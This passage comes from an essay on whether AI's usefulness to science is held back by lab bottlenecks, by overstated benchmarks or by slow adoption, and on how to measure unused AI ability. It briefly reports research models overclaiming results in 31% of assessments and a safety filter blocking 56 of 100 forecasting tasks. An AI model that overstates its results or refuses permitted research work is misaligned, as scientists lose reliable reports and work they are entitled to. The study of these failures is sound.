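The most direct reply is that people will automate the bottlenecks too. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that Jones and Tonetti assume new ideas improve all tasks at once, whereas in practice companies would aim their research at their bottlenecks. A robot that can run experiments is worth more as experiments become scarcer. Coey also suggests treating AI systems as a new kind of worker whose numbers can grow quickly, which would relieve the shortage of human labour that slows growth in the model. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects automation to come much earlier than economists assume, and predicts economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in the fastest scenario that Charles Jones was presenting by then.

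This reply accepts the formula but disputes the value of s. If robots and agents raised AI's share of the work from 40% to 90%, the ceiling would rise from 1.67 to 10. But the last tasks are likely to be the hardest to automate, and more money can't shorten all of them. Researchers may be able to replace a slow animal study with a cell culture or a computer model, but they first have to show that the substitute predicts the same outcome, and for a drug, a regulator has to agree.

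Better ideas can also get more out of each experiment, a gain left out of Amdahl's law, which covers only time. In the chapter *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) divide research into asking questions, generating ideas, designing candidates and testing them. They model scientific productivity by multiplying together a team's performance at each stage. If AI doubles the share of designs that work, a laboratory gets twice as many successes from the same number of tests. Claude's protein designs fit this pattern, because more of them bound to their targets than is typical.

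The gain depends on whether AI can tell good candidates from bad ones, and agreement with experts doesn't establish that. A reader of Blekhman's essay raised this problem about Robin, an AI system that identified a possible treatment for a common cause of blindness. Robin's developers had checked its rankings for consistency and against experts' preferences. The reader proposed testing a few low-ranked candidates alongside the top-ranked ones in each round to see whether the top-ranked ones succeed more often. The laboratory had changed Robin's proposed experiment before starting it, using beads and a standard cell line because they were quicker to obtain than the materials Robin had specified.

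The electrification story leaves out a third possibility, which is that AI agents can do some of the work of adopting AI, whereas a dynamo couldn't redesign a factory. Agents can write the software that connects an instrument to a database, convert old files to a common format, draft a protocol for an ethics committee and teach a newcomer to use the system. The 329.5 hours spent on nine cancer-imaging files went to this kind of task. BootLoops already does a little of it, since the model that runs the toolkit writes any missing programs. If agents take over enough of this work, each new model should be easier to adopt than the last. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually, but only at first.

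Agents, however, can't give permission or take responsibility. An agent may draft an ethics application in minutes, but the committee still has to meet, and its members may read more slowly if they suspect nobody wrote the application with care. A laboratory head who must answer for a result will want someone to check it. So AI should ease adoption most where the obstacle is work, such as reformatting data, and least where it is trust or authority.

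### Where the queues should form

If experiments and checking set the pace, we would expect scientists to use AI heavily and report saving time while their confirmed results grow much more slowly. We would also expect unfinished work to pile up at whichever stage AI doesn't speed up. Suppose a laboratory thinks of ten good hypotheses a month and tests all ten. With AI, it thinks of 30 and tests 12. Its output has risen by a fifth, but after a year it has 216 untested hypotheses. The growing backlogs that scientists reported to Codreanu and colleagues and the shortage of reviewers at astronomy journals both fit this pattern. In *AI-integrated research; a novel tradeoff and partial solution*, the economist Jason Fletcher describes the same effect in his own work, where AI moves every project forward by one step and creates a new bottleneck.

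As analysis becomes cheap, it should also take up a smaller share of research budgets, just as computers now take up a smaller share of business income. A larger share should go to experiments, technicians and checking. Salaries and waiting times should rise fastest for the people and instruments that AI can't replace.

Flat results over a year or two won't settle the question, because factories gained little from electricity until they changed their layout. A fairer test would compare laboratories that have only bought AI tools with those that have also reorganised around them, as Capable did. It would also need a third group that reorganised without AI, since pre-approved protocols and veterinarians on standby would speed up almost any laboratory that works with animals.

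## The view that the gap is smaller than test scores suggest

OpenAI and Blekhman disagree about what holds science back, but neither disputes that AI can do much of the work. Sceptics about benchmarks dispute this. If a biologist tries a model on a real problem, gets a confident wrong answer and goes back to working by hand, no ability has gone unused. Test scores that overstate AI's ability therefore overstate the overhang.

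### Why research is harder than a test

Twelve models scored above 95% on well-posed calculations in quantum field theory, according to *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026). Schwartz's December 2025 calculation was in the same area of physics, but Claude needed his close supervision to get it right. That was an older model, which explains some of the difference, but research also requires things that a test doesn't.

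A test question presents a solvable problem with the facts needed to solve it, and its answer is already known. A researcher has to find the problem, decide which facts matter and work without an answer key. Mistakes also take much more work to find in research, because a scientist may have to repeat the analysis, whereas a grader only has to compare two answers. Code can run without trouble while carrying out the wrong procedure, as Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI for Auto-Research*. The result may then shape the next experiment.

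Suppose a task takes a scientist ten hours by hand, and checking a model's attempt takes three. If the attempt is wrong, the scientist has to do the task anyway. A model that succeeds three-quarters of the time cuts the expected total to 5.5 hours, but one that succeeds a quarter of the time raises it to 10.5. It is sensible for the scientist to ignore the weaker model, even if its success rate would put it at the top of a leaderboard.

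Models can also score well on a test without having the ability it is named for. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes models that got top marks on questions about chest X-rays without being given the X-rays, probably by picking up patterns in the wording. It also describes contradictory results on two similar benchmarks, CORE-Bench Hard and ReplicationBench, so at least one of them must be a poor measure of the ability both are supposed to test.

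### From olympiad questions to real requests

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from OpenAI, compares models' performance on exam questions and research questions. Former medallists and coaches from international science olympiads wrote the 100 published olympiad-style questions, each answered with a number, a formula or a short phrase. Working scientists wrote another 60 questions, each a piece of a research project that should take at least three to five hours. Answers to these are marked out of ten and need at least seven points to count as a success. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, solved 77% of the olympiad questions and 25% of the research questions. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 71% and 18%, The Decoder reports.

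Some of that drop comes from the way OpenAI built the test. The writers threw out or changed questions that the company's own models answered well, and an answer worth six points counts as a failure. No human experts sat the test, so we don't know what a good score would be. But in one respect, even the research questions make the models look more capable than they are, because somebody had already stated each problem clearly and knew how to solve it.

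Real requests are messier than test questions. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the first message from each of 178 sessions on K-Dense Web, a research agent that their company runs, along with any files the user had attached. Three language models judged the results. For Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two best models, most of the judges thought the user would have been fully satisfied in 75% and 71% of cases respectively, compared with 40% across all nine models. The most common fault was overclaiming, which the judges found in 31% of their assessments, and every model scored higher for communication than for scientific accuracy. That combination makes checking harder, because a wrong answer can be as well written as a right one.

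These success rates are rough, because the strictest judge approved 22% of the runs and the most lenient 49%, and no scientist confirmed either verdict. But results for laboratory work are similar. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) tests models on changes that scientists made to published laboratory protocols, and the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 59.2%.

### Predicting results in advance

Scientists have to judge which ideas will work before they spend money on them. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested whether AI models can make such judgments using CUSP, a collection of 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. They turned the advances into questions about whether each would happen by a given date, which approach would achieve it, how the model would go about it, and when the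 result would appear. The main results cover only advances made after a model's training data ends.

GPT-5.4 picked the right approach from four options 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It was right only 49% of the time when predicting whether an advance would happen at all. None of the six models scored above 53% on those questions, which is less than the 57% they would have scored by answering "no" every time. When GPT-5.4 had to propose its own approach, its proposals averaged only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to the approach that had worked.

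The yes-or-no result is less damning than it looks. One question asked whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a certain kind of drug strengthens the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening the opioids' side effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered no, reasoning that such a specific finding was unlikely to appear by then. The finding did appear, but the reasoning was sound. Many of the false claims are altered versions of real findings, and a scientist might also struggle to tell which version somebody would publish.

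In the one comparison that Wu and colleagues ran between people and a model, people correctly answered 73% of yes-or-no questions about 100 advances in AI, against 52.5% for GPT-4o with the same evidence. But GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and some participants may have partly remembered news of the advances. The other models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 and GPT-OSS-20B. By late 2026, all of these models were well behind the strongest public ones.

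*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, all from September. Each model received the full description of a set of experiments and had to rank them by outcome, for example ranking 13 additives by the yield each would give in a chemical reaction. It had up to eight hours, a graphics processor and web access, but wasn't allowed to look up the results. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0.

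On 100 tasks from published papers, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 0.478, and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.431. A typical run put 64% of pairs of experiments in the right order, compared with 50% for random guessing. Claude's safety filter blocked 56 of the 100 tasks as possible biological risks, so its average comes mostly from materials science. Tu and colleagues also left out comparisons that a model could get right just by extending a trend, which makes the test harder than everyday laboratory work.

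Another 16 tasks came from unpublished experiments, whose results no model could have seen. Of the 13 setups tested, which included GPT-6 Astra at two levels of effort, 12 beat random ranking. Results varied widely by measurement. Every setup scored between 0.89 and 0.95 when ranking battery electrolytes by how well they conduct ions. None scored above 0.07 when ranking electrolytes from the same series by the range of voltages they can withstand, and one scored −0.55.

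The failures often came from calculating the wrong thing. In one task, all 13 setups spent hours on quantum chemistry to rank eight molecules by how efficiently they fluoresce. Five ranked them by the ways an excited molecule loses its energy, and scored between 0.55 and 0.88. Four ranked them mainly by how strongly the molecule emits light, and scored between −0.50 and 0.17. All of them could run the calculations, but they judged differently what to calculate, which a well-posed question usually specifies.

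Tu and colleagues had no human scores for comparison. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human experts on 405 questions about the results of recent experiments. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, got between 14% and 26% right, and the experts got about 20%. If experts do no better, low scores on such tests can't show that scientists are right to ignore AI.

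However, the experts could tell which of their predictions were reliable. They were right about 5% of the time on outcomes they considered unpredictable without an experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time either way. An expert can therefore skip some experiments with predictable results, but someone relying on a model would have to run them all. Newer models may share this weakness. In Science Prediction Universe, 63 of the models' reports included an estimate of their own score, and these estimates were almost unrelated to the real scores.

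### Reliability over many steps

Research projects consist of many steps that depend on one another. If a model completes each of ten steps correctly 95% of the time, it finishes all ten without a mistake only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). This assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
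| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

Claude's plan for Schwartz's paper had 102 tasks. If Claude had a 99% chance of getting each task right, it would have had only slightly more than a one-in-three chance of completing them all without an error. The same model would score 99% on a benchmark made up of single steps.

Real errors are not independent. If a model fails mainly on certain kinds of project, its mistakes are concentrated there, and more of the other projects are free of errors than the table implies. This helps only if the scientist can tell which projects are error-free.

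The same arithmetic applies to the length of tasks. Researchers often measure a model by the longest task it completes half the time, with length measured in hours of human work. If the risk of failure is constant from hour to hour, a model that completes ten-hour tasks half the time would complete three-hour tasks about 80% of the time. It would reach 99% only on tasks shorter than nine minutes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a slightly steeper fall, in which the task length at 80% reliability is roughly a quarter of the length at 50%.

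Giving a model several attempts at a problem helps only if somebody can recognise the right answer. On *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a test of unconventional scientific thinking, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 26% of the problems in a single attempt. With five attempts at each problem, it solved 50% at least once. Without the grader's answer key, a physicist with five conflicting answers still has to work out which of them, if any, is right.

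### Newer models, better elicitation and expert help

Defenders of AI's usefulness reply that such results go out of date within months. GPT-5.4 solved 0.9% of the problems in *DiscoverPhysics*, and its successor GPT-5.5 solved 21.7%. Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with unfamiliar rules. R&D World reports that every frontier model scored below 1% when the test came out in 2026. In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%.

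Models aren't improving that quickly at everything scientists need. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared models' reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, combining how many of the real problems a model found and how many of its criticisms were sound into a single score. The newer GPT-5.4 scored only 41, below GPT-5.2's 47, because it found fewer of the problems. A better score on research questions doesn't guarantee better work on real requests either. LLM Stats' *FrontierScience Research* lists Meta's Muse Spark at 38.3%, well above GPT-5.2's 25%. Yet a later version, Muse Spark 1.2, was among the three weakest models in K-Bench, where more than half of its runs stopped before finishing.

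Better elicitation also raises scores. More reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score on FrontierScience's research questions from 18% to 25%. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the puzzle games depended on software that preserved its reasoning from one move to the next. Brueckner and colleagues ran every model without the scientific databases and specialised instructions that K-Dense's customers get, so a well-equipped laboratory might get better results than they did. But extra effort doesn't fix a bad choice of method. In Science Prediction Universe, GPT-6 Astra typically ran almost five times as long at its highest setting as at its medium one, and its rankings were no more accurate.

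A more fundamental objection is that these tests don't reflect how scientists use AI. Scientists review and correct its work along the way, whereas K-Bench ends after the user's first message. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and an expert catches and corrects four out of five errors as they occur, the two together get each step right 99% of the time. The chance of finishing ten steps without an uncorrected error then rises from 60% to 90%. Kong and colleagues, who surveyed AI across the research process, similarly conclude that it is most dependable on structured tasks that somebody can check, with researchers in charge.

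This objection is largely right, and Schwartz's paper is a good example. It also supports judging AI by what the expert and the model achieve together, counting the hours the expert spends. Human help doesn't always add much, though. Experts' background notes in Sehwag and colleagues' test raised the models' scores by only about three percentage points. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two alone, although most of those experiments used older and simpler systems.

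### What would count against this view

Some evidence already counts against this view. Etienne's forest equation and the data project at the University of Virginia both involved real ability that nobody was using. AI has also proved famous conjectures, so it can solve some problems that have no known answer, though formal proofs are unusually easy to check. The sceptics' case is therefore strongest for work that is both open-ended and hard to check.

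A laboratory could test this view directly. It would take the next 50 analyses on its list, excluding any it already gives to AI, and randomly assign half to scientists who have the best available model and are properly trained to use it. The other half would go to equally skilled colleagues working without AI. The laboratory would count all the hours worked, including time spent checking and fixing the analyses, and outside specialists would look for errors without knowing which analyses had used AI. If the group with AI finished much sooner and made no more mistakes, benchmarks would not be overstating AI's usefulness for that kind of work.

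Knowing what scientists who rarely use AI have already tried would also help settle whether the sceptics are right. If they are, most of these scientists should have tried a recent model on their own problems and found it inadequate. If most have never tried one, or gave up after using a model from 2024, their low use is little evidence of what current models can do.

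## What scientists use AI for, compared with what it can do

A more direct way to measure the gap is to list research tasks, score how well AI could do each one, and count how often scientists ask it to. *AI for scientific discovery* (Anthropic, November 2026) does this with a list of 7,262 research tasks, a survey of 528 scientists and records of 207,049 research sessions in which people used Anthropic's model Claude. One of its lead authors is Benjamin Jones, the economist who modelled how the weakest tasks hold back the rest of a research project, and the study ends with similar estimates of how far AI could raise output.

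### Matching sessions to tasks

The task list comes from SciNet, a database that the Stanford economist Lukas Althoff, another of the lead authors, built with Cristian Alamos. They modelled it on O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and used language models to write the task descriptions. According to Park's (2026) Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*, they checked the list against thousands of papers and published laboratory protocols. The version Anthropic used covers 34 fields and 318 subfields. It also estimates how many hours a year researchers spend on each task, and every comparison between AI use and working time depends on those estimates.

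The sessions date from 2 August to 30 September 2026. Of these, 128,914 took place in Claude's general apps for chat and office work, which I'll call Claude chat, and 78,135 in Claude Code, its coding agent. One classifier, a language model, labeled each session as scientific research or not, and a second assigned it to one field, one subfield and one task. Anthropic kept only those labels, so its researchers never saw anyone's hypotheses, data or unpublished results.

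Because of this privacy, nobody could compare the labels with the real conversations, so Anthropic tested the classifier on 5,000 synthetic transcripts whose correct labels it knew. The classifier got the field right 83% of the time, the subfield 74% and the task 69%. Half of the transcripts still contained the wording of the correct label, which made the job easier. On the other half, task accuracy was 64%. Real scientists probably describe their work less clearly than synthetic ones do, so accuracy on real sessions may be lower still.

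Many of these errors do little harm. For example, if the classifier confuses two kinds of data analysis, the session still counts as data analysis. Anthropic also repeated its calculations using only the roughly 60% of sessions that the classifier was most confident about, and the main correlations changed by no more than 0.04. But this check wouldn't catch errors that the classifier makes consistently and with high confidence, such as labeling discussions of new hypotheses as analysis.

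The sample also leaves out some of the deepest use. Anthropic included only individual plans, and for Claude Code it counted only sessions in which a person took part. A laboratory whose software sends every new measurement to Claude overnight wouldn't appear in the figures.

### Where the sessions go

Anthropic grouped the tasks into eight categories. Scientists spend more time on some categories than on others, so raw session counts are a poor measure of where they favour AI. The use ratio is a category's share of Claude sessions divided by its share of research time. A ratio above 1 means scientists use Claude for that kind of work more often than the time it takes would suggest.

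| Category | Share of research time | Claude chat sessions | Use ratio | Claude Code sessions | Use ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 1.2 | 48.1% | 1.7 |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 2.0 | 17.6% | 1.1 |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 0.4 | 11.9% | 0.4 |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 0.6 | 2.1% | 0.3 |
| The other four categories | 20.7% | 18.6% | 0.9 | 20.3% | 1.0 |

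Per hour spent on each activity, scientists open about five times as many chat sessions for writing as for gathering data. Drafting manuscripts is the most common single task both in chat, where it accounts for 18.6% of sessions, and in Claude Code, where it accounts for 11.1% even though the tool is made for programmers.

Data gathering has a low ratio mainly because much of it is physical. Park notes that use is lowest for work such as collecting clinical and biochemical data, while collecting data online can account for more than its share of sessions. Most of the shortfall in this category isn't overhang, because Claude can't do physical tasks such as taking a blood sample.

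The low figure for ideas is harder to explain, because the scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked ideas and hypotheses as most important to research results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) gives the company's possible explanations. Scientists may come up with ideas during sessions that the classifier files under another task, which would make the low figure a measurement error. They may prefer to think of ideas themselves, which would leave an ability unused by choice. Or they may find current AI too limited, and if they are right, no ability is going unused. The survey can't show which explanation holds for science as a whole, because most respondents were active AI users in the life and health sciences.

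Use also varies widely between fields. Computer scientists make up 4.3% of the world's researchers, but their field accounts for 11.9% of research sessions in Claude chat and 32.7% in Claude Code. AI and machine learning, a subfield with 1.2% of researchers, accounts for 15.2% of Claude Code sessions, almost 13 times its share of researchers. The classifier assigned fields by the subject of the research, so a biologist who writes code still counts as a biologist. Chemistry and medicine account for a smaller share of use than of researchers.

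However, computing and laboratory fields overlap. Computational biologists and computational neuroscientists use AI heavily, and so do roboticists, even though they build physical machines. A university that wants to know where its AI accounts will get the most use would therefore learn more from what its researchers do each day than from their department names.

### What a use ratio can and cannot show

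Use ratios compare tasks with one another, so they can't show whether scientists use AI enough. Multiplying each ratio by its category's share of research time gives that category's share of sessions, and these shares always add up to 100%. If every scientist used Claude twice as often for everything, no ratio would change. If scientists stopped using Claude chat for writing, the ratio for data gathering would rise from 0.4 to 0.6, even if they gathered data exactly as before.

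Sessions also vary in how much work they replace. A request to shorten an abstract counts as one session, and so does an analysis that runs all afternoon. If the average writing session replaced ten minutes of a scientist's work and the average analysis session replaced two hours, analysis would account for nearly 13 times as much of the work that Claude takes over as writing, even though the two categories have almost equal shares of chat sessions.

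Random labelling errors make the differences between categories look smaller than they are. As an extreme case, suppose the 31% of labels that are wrong are spread randomly across categories in proportion to research time. The measured ratio would then be 0.31 plus 0.69 times the true ratio. The true ratio would be about 2.4 for writing, compared with the measured 2.0, and about 0.1 for data gathering.

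Errors that favour one category are more worrying, especially for small categories. If 3% of all chat sessions were counted as data analysis but were really about ideas, the ratio for ideas would be 1.0 instead of 0.6, and there would be no need to explain why scientists neglect AI for their most important work. The ratio for data analysis would only fall from 1.2 to 1.1. I therefore trust the finding that scientists use AI much more for writing than for gathering data, but not the finding that they avoid it when looking for ideas.

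### How use rises with capability

A low ratio can mean that AI can't do the work or that scientists haven't asked it to. To distinguish these, Anthropic had a language model score each task's "theoretical AI capability". The highest-scoring fifth of tasks had about twice as large a share of Claude chat sessions as of research time, and about four times as large a share of Claude Code sessions. If those tasks take up a fifth of research time, they account for roughly 40% of chat sessions and 80% of Claude Code sessions. Scientists hardly used Claude for the lowest-scoring fifth, which contains most of the physical tasks.

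So scientists already tend to use AI for the kinds of work that suit it. This counts against one version of the adoption view, in which they mostly don't know what the models are good for. It fits better with a gap in depth, in which scientists hand over less of each task than the models could do. Session counts can't show this gap, because asking AI to fix one line of code and giving it a whole calculation each count as one session.

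The pattern may also be partly circular. Language models wrote the task descriptions, scored AI's capability at each task and sorted the sessions by task. If a model rates coding highly because its training data includes many accounts of people coding with AI, its score partly reflects how often people use AI for coding, so high scores would naturally go with high use. This doesn't affect the result for the lowest fifth, because it's clear without a model's score that Claude can't do tasks such as feeding mice. Scores for tasks in the middle, such as designing an experiment, are much less certain.

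Records of whether AI succeeded would be a better guide than a model's opinion of whether it could. Anthropic tried this for work in general, using two million transcripts from November 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that Claude succeeded at about 60% of tasks sent through the company's programming interface that would take a person less than an hour, and about 45% of those that would take more than five hours. In chat, Anthropic estimated that the success rate would stay above 50% for tasks of up to about 19 hours. The company attributes the difference to people correcting Claude as they go.

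Those success rates come from older models, and Claude itself judged what counted as success. People also tend to bring AI the jobs they expect it to manage, so the rates are a poor guide to jobs they have never tried. Even so, when Anthropic used them to allow for failures, its forecast of how much AI would add to annual growth in American labour productivity fell from 1.8 percentage points to between 1.0 and 1.2. A similar correction to the capability scores for research could shrink the apparent overhang considerably.

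Software can also affect how much work scientists delegate to AI. In biology and biomedicine, Claude worked with a high degree of autonomy in 73.3% of sessions in Claude Science, Anthropic's desktop program for research, compared with 23.7% in ordinary Claude, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026). Scientists who install a special program probably have bigger jobs for it, which would explain part of the difference. Still, the figures partly support the argument that ordinary chatbots hold scientists back.

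### From capability to output

新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports Anthropic's estimate that current AI could take over between 27% and 52% of the hours researchers spend on a new study if they used it wherever it is capable. The median is 38%, which the article equates with almost two days of a five-day week. But by SciNet's estimates, researchers spend 63.4% of their time on teaching, peer review and other work outside research. If the 38% applies only to the remainder, AI could take over about 14% of the week, or less than one day.

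The company then used such shares to build scenarios for how much research a fixed budget could produce. In the first scenario, all scientists make full use of today's AI, while in the most ambitious one, AI can do all the non-physical work in a research project.

| Field | Output with full use of today's AI | Output if AI does all non-physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 times | 15–16 times |
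| Computer science | 1.96 times | 15–16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 3–4 times |

Amdahl's law offers a rough check on these figures. It gives a gain of 1.37 if AI instantly does 27% of the work and 2.08 if it does 52%, and the estimates for today's AI fall within that range. The long-run figure for chemistry is above the limit the law sets for laboratory fields. Radar Digital reports that scientists in these fields spend about 40% of their time on physical work, and if AI doesn't speed up that work, the gain can be at most 2.5.

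Jones's less strict formula does fit. With θ at −1, as in his median field, an AI that does a share s of the work and is a times as productive as people raises output by a factor of

(1 − s + s/√a)^(−2).

Suppose AI is 16 times as productive as people. If a statistician's research involves no physical work, s is 1 and output rises 16 times. In chemistry, s is 0.6 and output rises (0.4 + 0.6/4)^(−2) times, or 3.3 times. The same assumption about AI therefore reproduces both long-run results. The formula also reproduces the gains from today's AI if that AI is about five times as productive as people and can take over 52% of the work in statistics and 28% in chemistry. Other combinations of assumptions might fit equally well, so this shows only that the scenarios are consistent with Jones's earlier work.

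The same calculation shows why the fields differ so much. While AI is weak, physical work is only one of several things it can't do for a chemist, and the gap between chemistry and statistics is modest. Once AI can do everything else, only the physical work remains, and further progress in AI adds less and less. Even with infinitely productive AI, chemistry's gain would stop at 6.25. A laboratory could get the same gain with AI only 16 times as productive as people if robots also halved the physical work, from 40% of the total to 20%.

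The scenarios estimate the quantity of research, and Anthropic presents them as results of its assumptions, not as forecasts. They don't fully allow for the cost of equipment and materials or for the quality of the hypotheses. Sixteen times as many statistical studies would add much less than sixteen times as much knowledge if most tested poor ideas. Scientists have also started to use AI, so if the baseline is research without it, some of the estimated doubling in statistics has already happened, and closing the rest of the gap would bring a smaller gain.

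### How ChatGPT users compare

OpenAI released its own study of scientists the day after Anthropic's. In it, Liao and colleagues examined messages from academics who had applied for a free plan that OpenAI launched in July 2026. They found that reading and writing take up over half of the average scientist's messages, whereas data analysis is the largest category on Claude. This difference may not be new, since Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026) reported in January that scientists and engineers used ChatGPT mostly for writing and communication, and least for analysis and calculations.

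The two companies' customers may differ, but so do their methods. Anthropic excluded sessions that it didn't class as core research tasks, and it counts every session equally, so a scientist with 200 sessions has 200 times the influence of a scientist with one. OpenAI's headline figure is an average over people. Suppose nine scientists each send ten messages, all about writing, and a tenth scientist sends 910 about code. Writing then makes up 90% of the average scientist's messages but only 9% of all messages. If heavy users do more analysis than light users, which seems likely, the difference in weighting alone could produce much of the contrast.

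Two figures on the use of AI for ideas also seem to disagree, possibly because one counts scientists and the other counts sessions. More than two-thirds of the scientists in OpenAI's study had used ChatGPT to find or improve ideas, according to UA.News' *Over two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT for ideas*, while only 4.2% of Claude's chat sessions were about ideas. If each of a scientist's sessions has a 4.2% chance of being about ideas, there is a 67% chance that at least one of 26 sessions will be. Most scientists may therefore ask AI for ideas occasionally, but few may do so regularly.

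Liao and colleagues also examined which parts of an idea come from the scientist and which from ChatGPT, which Anthropic's labels can't show. Scientists looking for a direction often ask ChatGPT to propose what to investigate. When working out a specific research question, they usually bring their own question or idea and ask ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. A count of sessions would not distinguish these uses, although scientists delegate more of the thinking in the first.

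Scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its answer after about a third of requests. For the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise, which suggests that they supervise ChatGPT most where mistakes are hardest to spot. When they didn't follow up, the answer was presumably good enough in some cases, but in others the scientist may have given up or checked it in a notebook that OpenAI can't see. The follow-up rate is therefore a poor measure of success, and it probably underestimates how much checking scientists do.

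OpenAI's survey of 251 scientists suggests that scientists may not use AI most where it saves the most time. Respondents estimated that programming would take almost three times as long without AI and generating ideas twice as long, yet most messages are about reading and writing. Al Bayan's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT.. والنتائج مفاجئة* (2026) reports a similar view from a metascience researcher at Yonsei University in South Korea, who thinks scientists still make fairly limited use of AI for data and software and have not exploited its full potential.

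In the same article, outside researchers criticize OpenAI's study because no person confirmed the labels, which were assigned automatically to protect privacy, and because the scientists had chosen to apply for the plan. Anthropic's study has both problems too. Neither company's data includes scientists who use no AI, and there may be many of them, at least for coding agents. *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?*, a summary of research on public code, reports that 2.1% of scientists with active accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub (331 of 15,933) had published changes made with Claude Code by February 2026.

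### A better index

An index of the overhang should use hours of work instead of sessions, and it should measure ability and use in the same units. For each task i, let hᵢ be the hours that scientists would spend on it without AI. Let cᵢ be the share of those hours that the best available AI could take over to an acceptable standard, after subtracting the time needed to check and correct it. Let uᵢ be the share that AI takes over now, net of checking in the same way. The overhang is then

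Σ hᵢ(cᵢ − uᵢ) / Σ hᵢ,

which is the fraction of all research work that AI could do but doesn't. If uᵢ is larger than cᵢ, scientists are giving AI work that it does badly. The index should report those tasks separately, because otherwise misuse in one place would cancel out unused ability in another.

Here is how it would work for an imaginary laboratory with 100 hours of research a week:

| Task | Hours without AI | Hours AI could take over | Hours AI takes over now | Gap |
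|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 40 | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Writing | 20 | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| Experiments | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The laboratory uses AI for 24 of the 38 hours of work that AI could take over, which leaves an overhang of 14 hours, or 14% of the laboratory's work. Data analysis accounts for 12 of those 14 hours. If every session replaced one hour of work, the use ratio would be 1.25 for data analysis and 2.5 for writing. Both ratios are above 1, which could be misread as showing that AI already does more than its share of the analysis.

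The index would need observed working hours, since SciNet's are estimates. Minnesota NLP, a research group at the University of Minnesota, is recruiting research teams willing to let it record their keystrokes, screens, meeting notes and documents for 12 months. Few laboratories would accept that, and those that do may not be typical. One-week diaries from a large sample of scientists would give less precise but more representative data, and the recordings could be used to check how accurate the diaries are.

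Measuring what AI could take over would require trials like the single-laboratory one that could test the sceptics' view, but on many more kinds of task. Nobody can run trials for all 7,262 tasks, but they could be grouped by SciNet's 34 fields and eight categories, which make 272 combinations. Twenty trials of each combination would take 5,440 trials, and a success rate near 50% in any one combination would still have a standard error of 11 percentage points. Using SciNet's six broad domains instead of the 34 fields would leave 48 combinations. A hundred trials of each would take 4,800 trials and cut the standard error to 5 points. The second design seems better to me, although it couldn't distinguish statistics from computer science.

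The participants in the trials should also be working scientists in the field, because trials with novices would underestimate what AI can do for a specialist. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that Claude does more work per instruction for people who know more about the subject.

To measure actual use, the index should start from a random sample of scientists rather than a company's accounts. Scientists who use no AI would count as zeros, and those who use three companies' products would count once. They could agree to share their logs from every product, including accounts their employers pay for, and to let auditors read a random selection of sessions. With a thousand sessions, the auditors could estimate the labels' accuracy on real conversations to within about three percentage points.

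Someone would still have to convert sessions into hours. Early results from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, suggest that a language model can help. METR found that Claude's estimates of how long programming tasks take correlated with known times from an earlier study of developers. But estimates that were always double the true time would also correlate perfectly with it, so they would need calibrating against the diaries. The conversion should also record whether a person or AI led the work. Anthropic already does something like this for its own research. Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* explains that the company distinguishes work on which AI collaborates with people from work that AI leads under supervision.

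METR got its data through a pilot scheme in which three outside groups studied roughly 250,000 Claude conversations. Anthropic (2026) says it could not veto inconvenient findings. But the groups saw only aggregated results, and Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories without anybody noticing. The privacy reviews also slowed the work. Such schemes could supply large numbers of sessions, and researchers could use the sample of consenting scientists to check how far to trust the labels.

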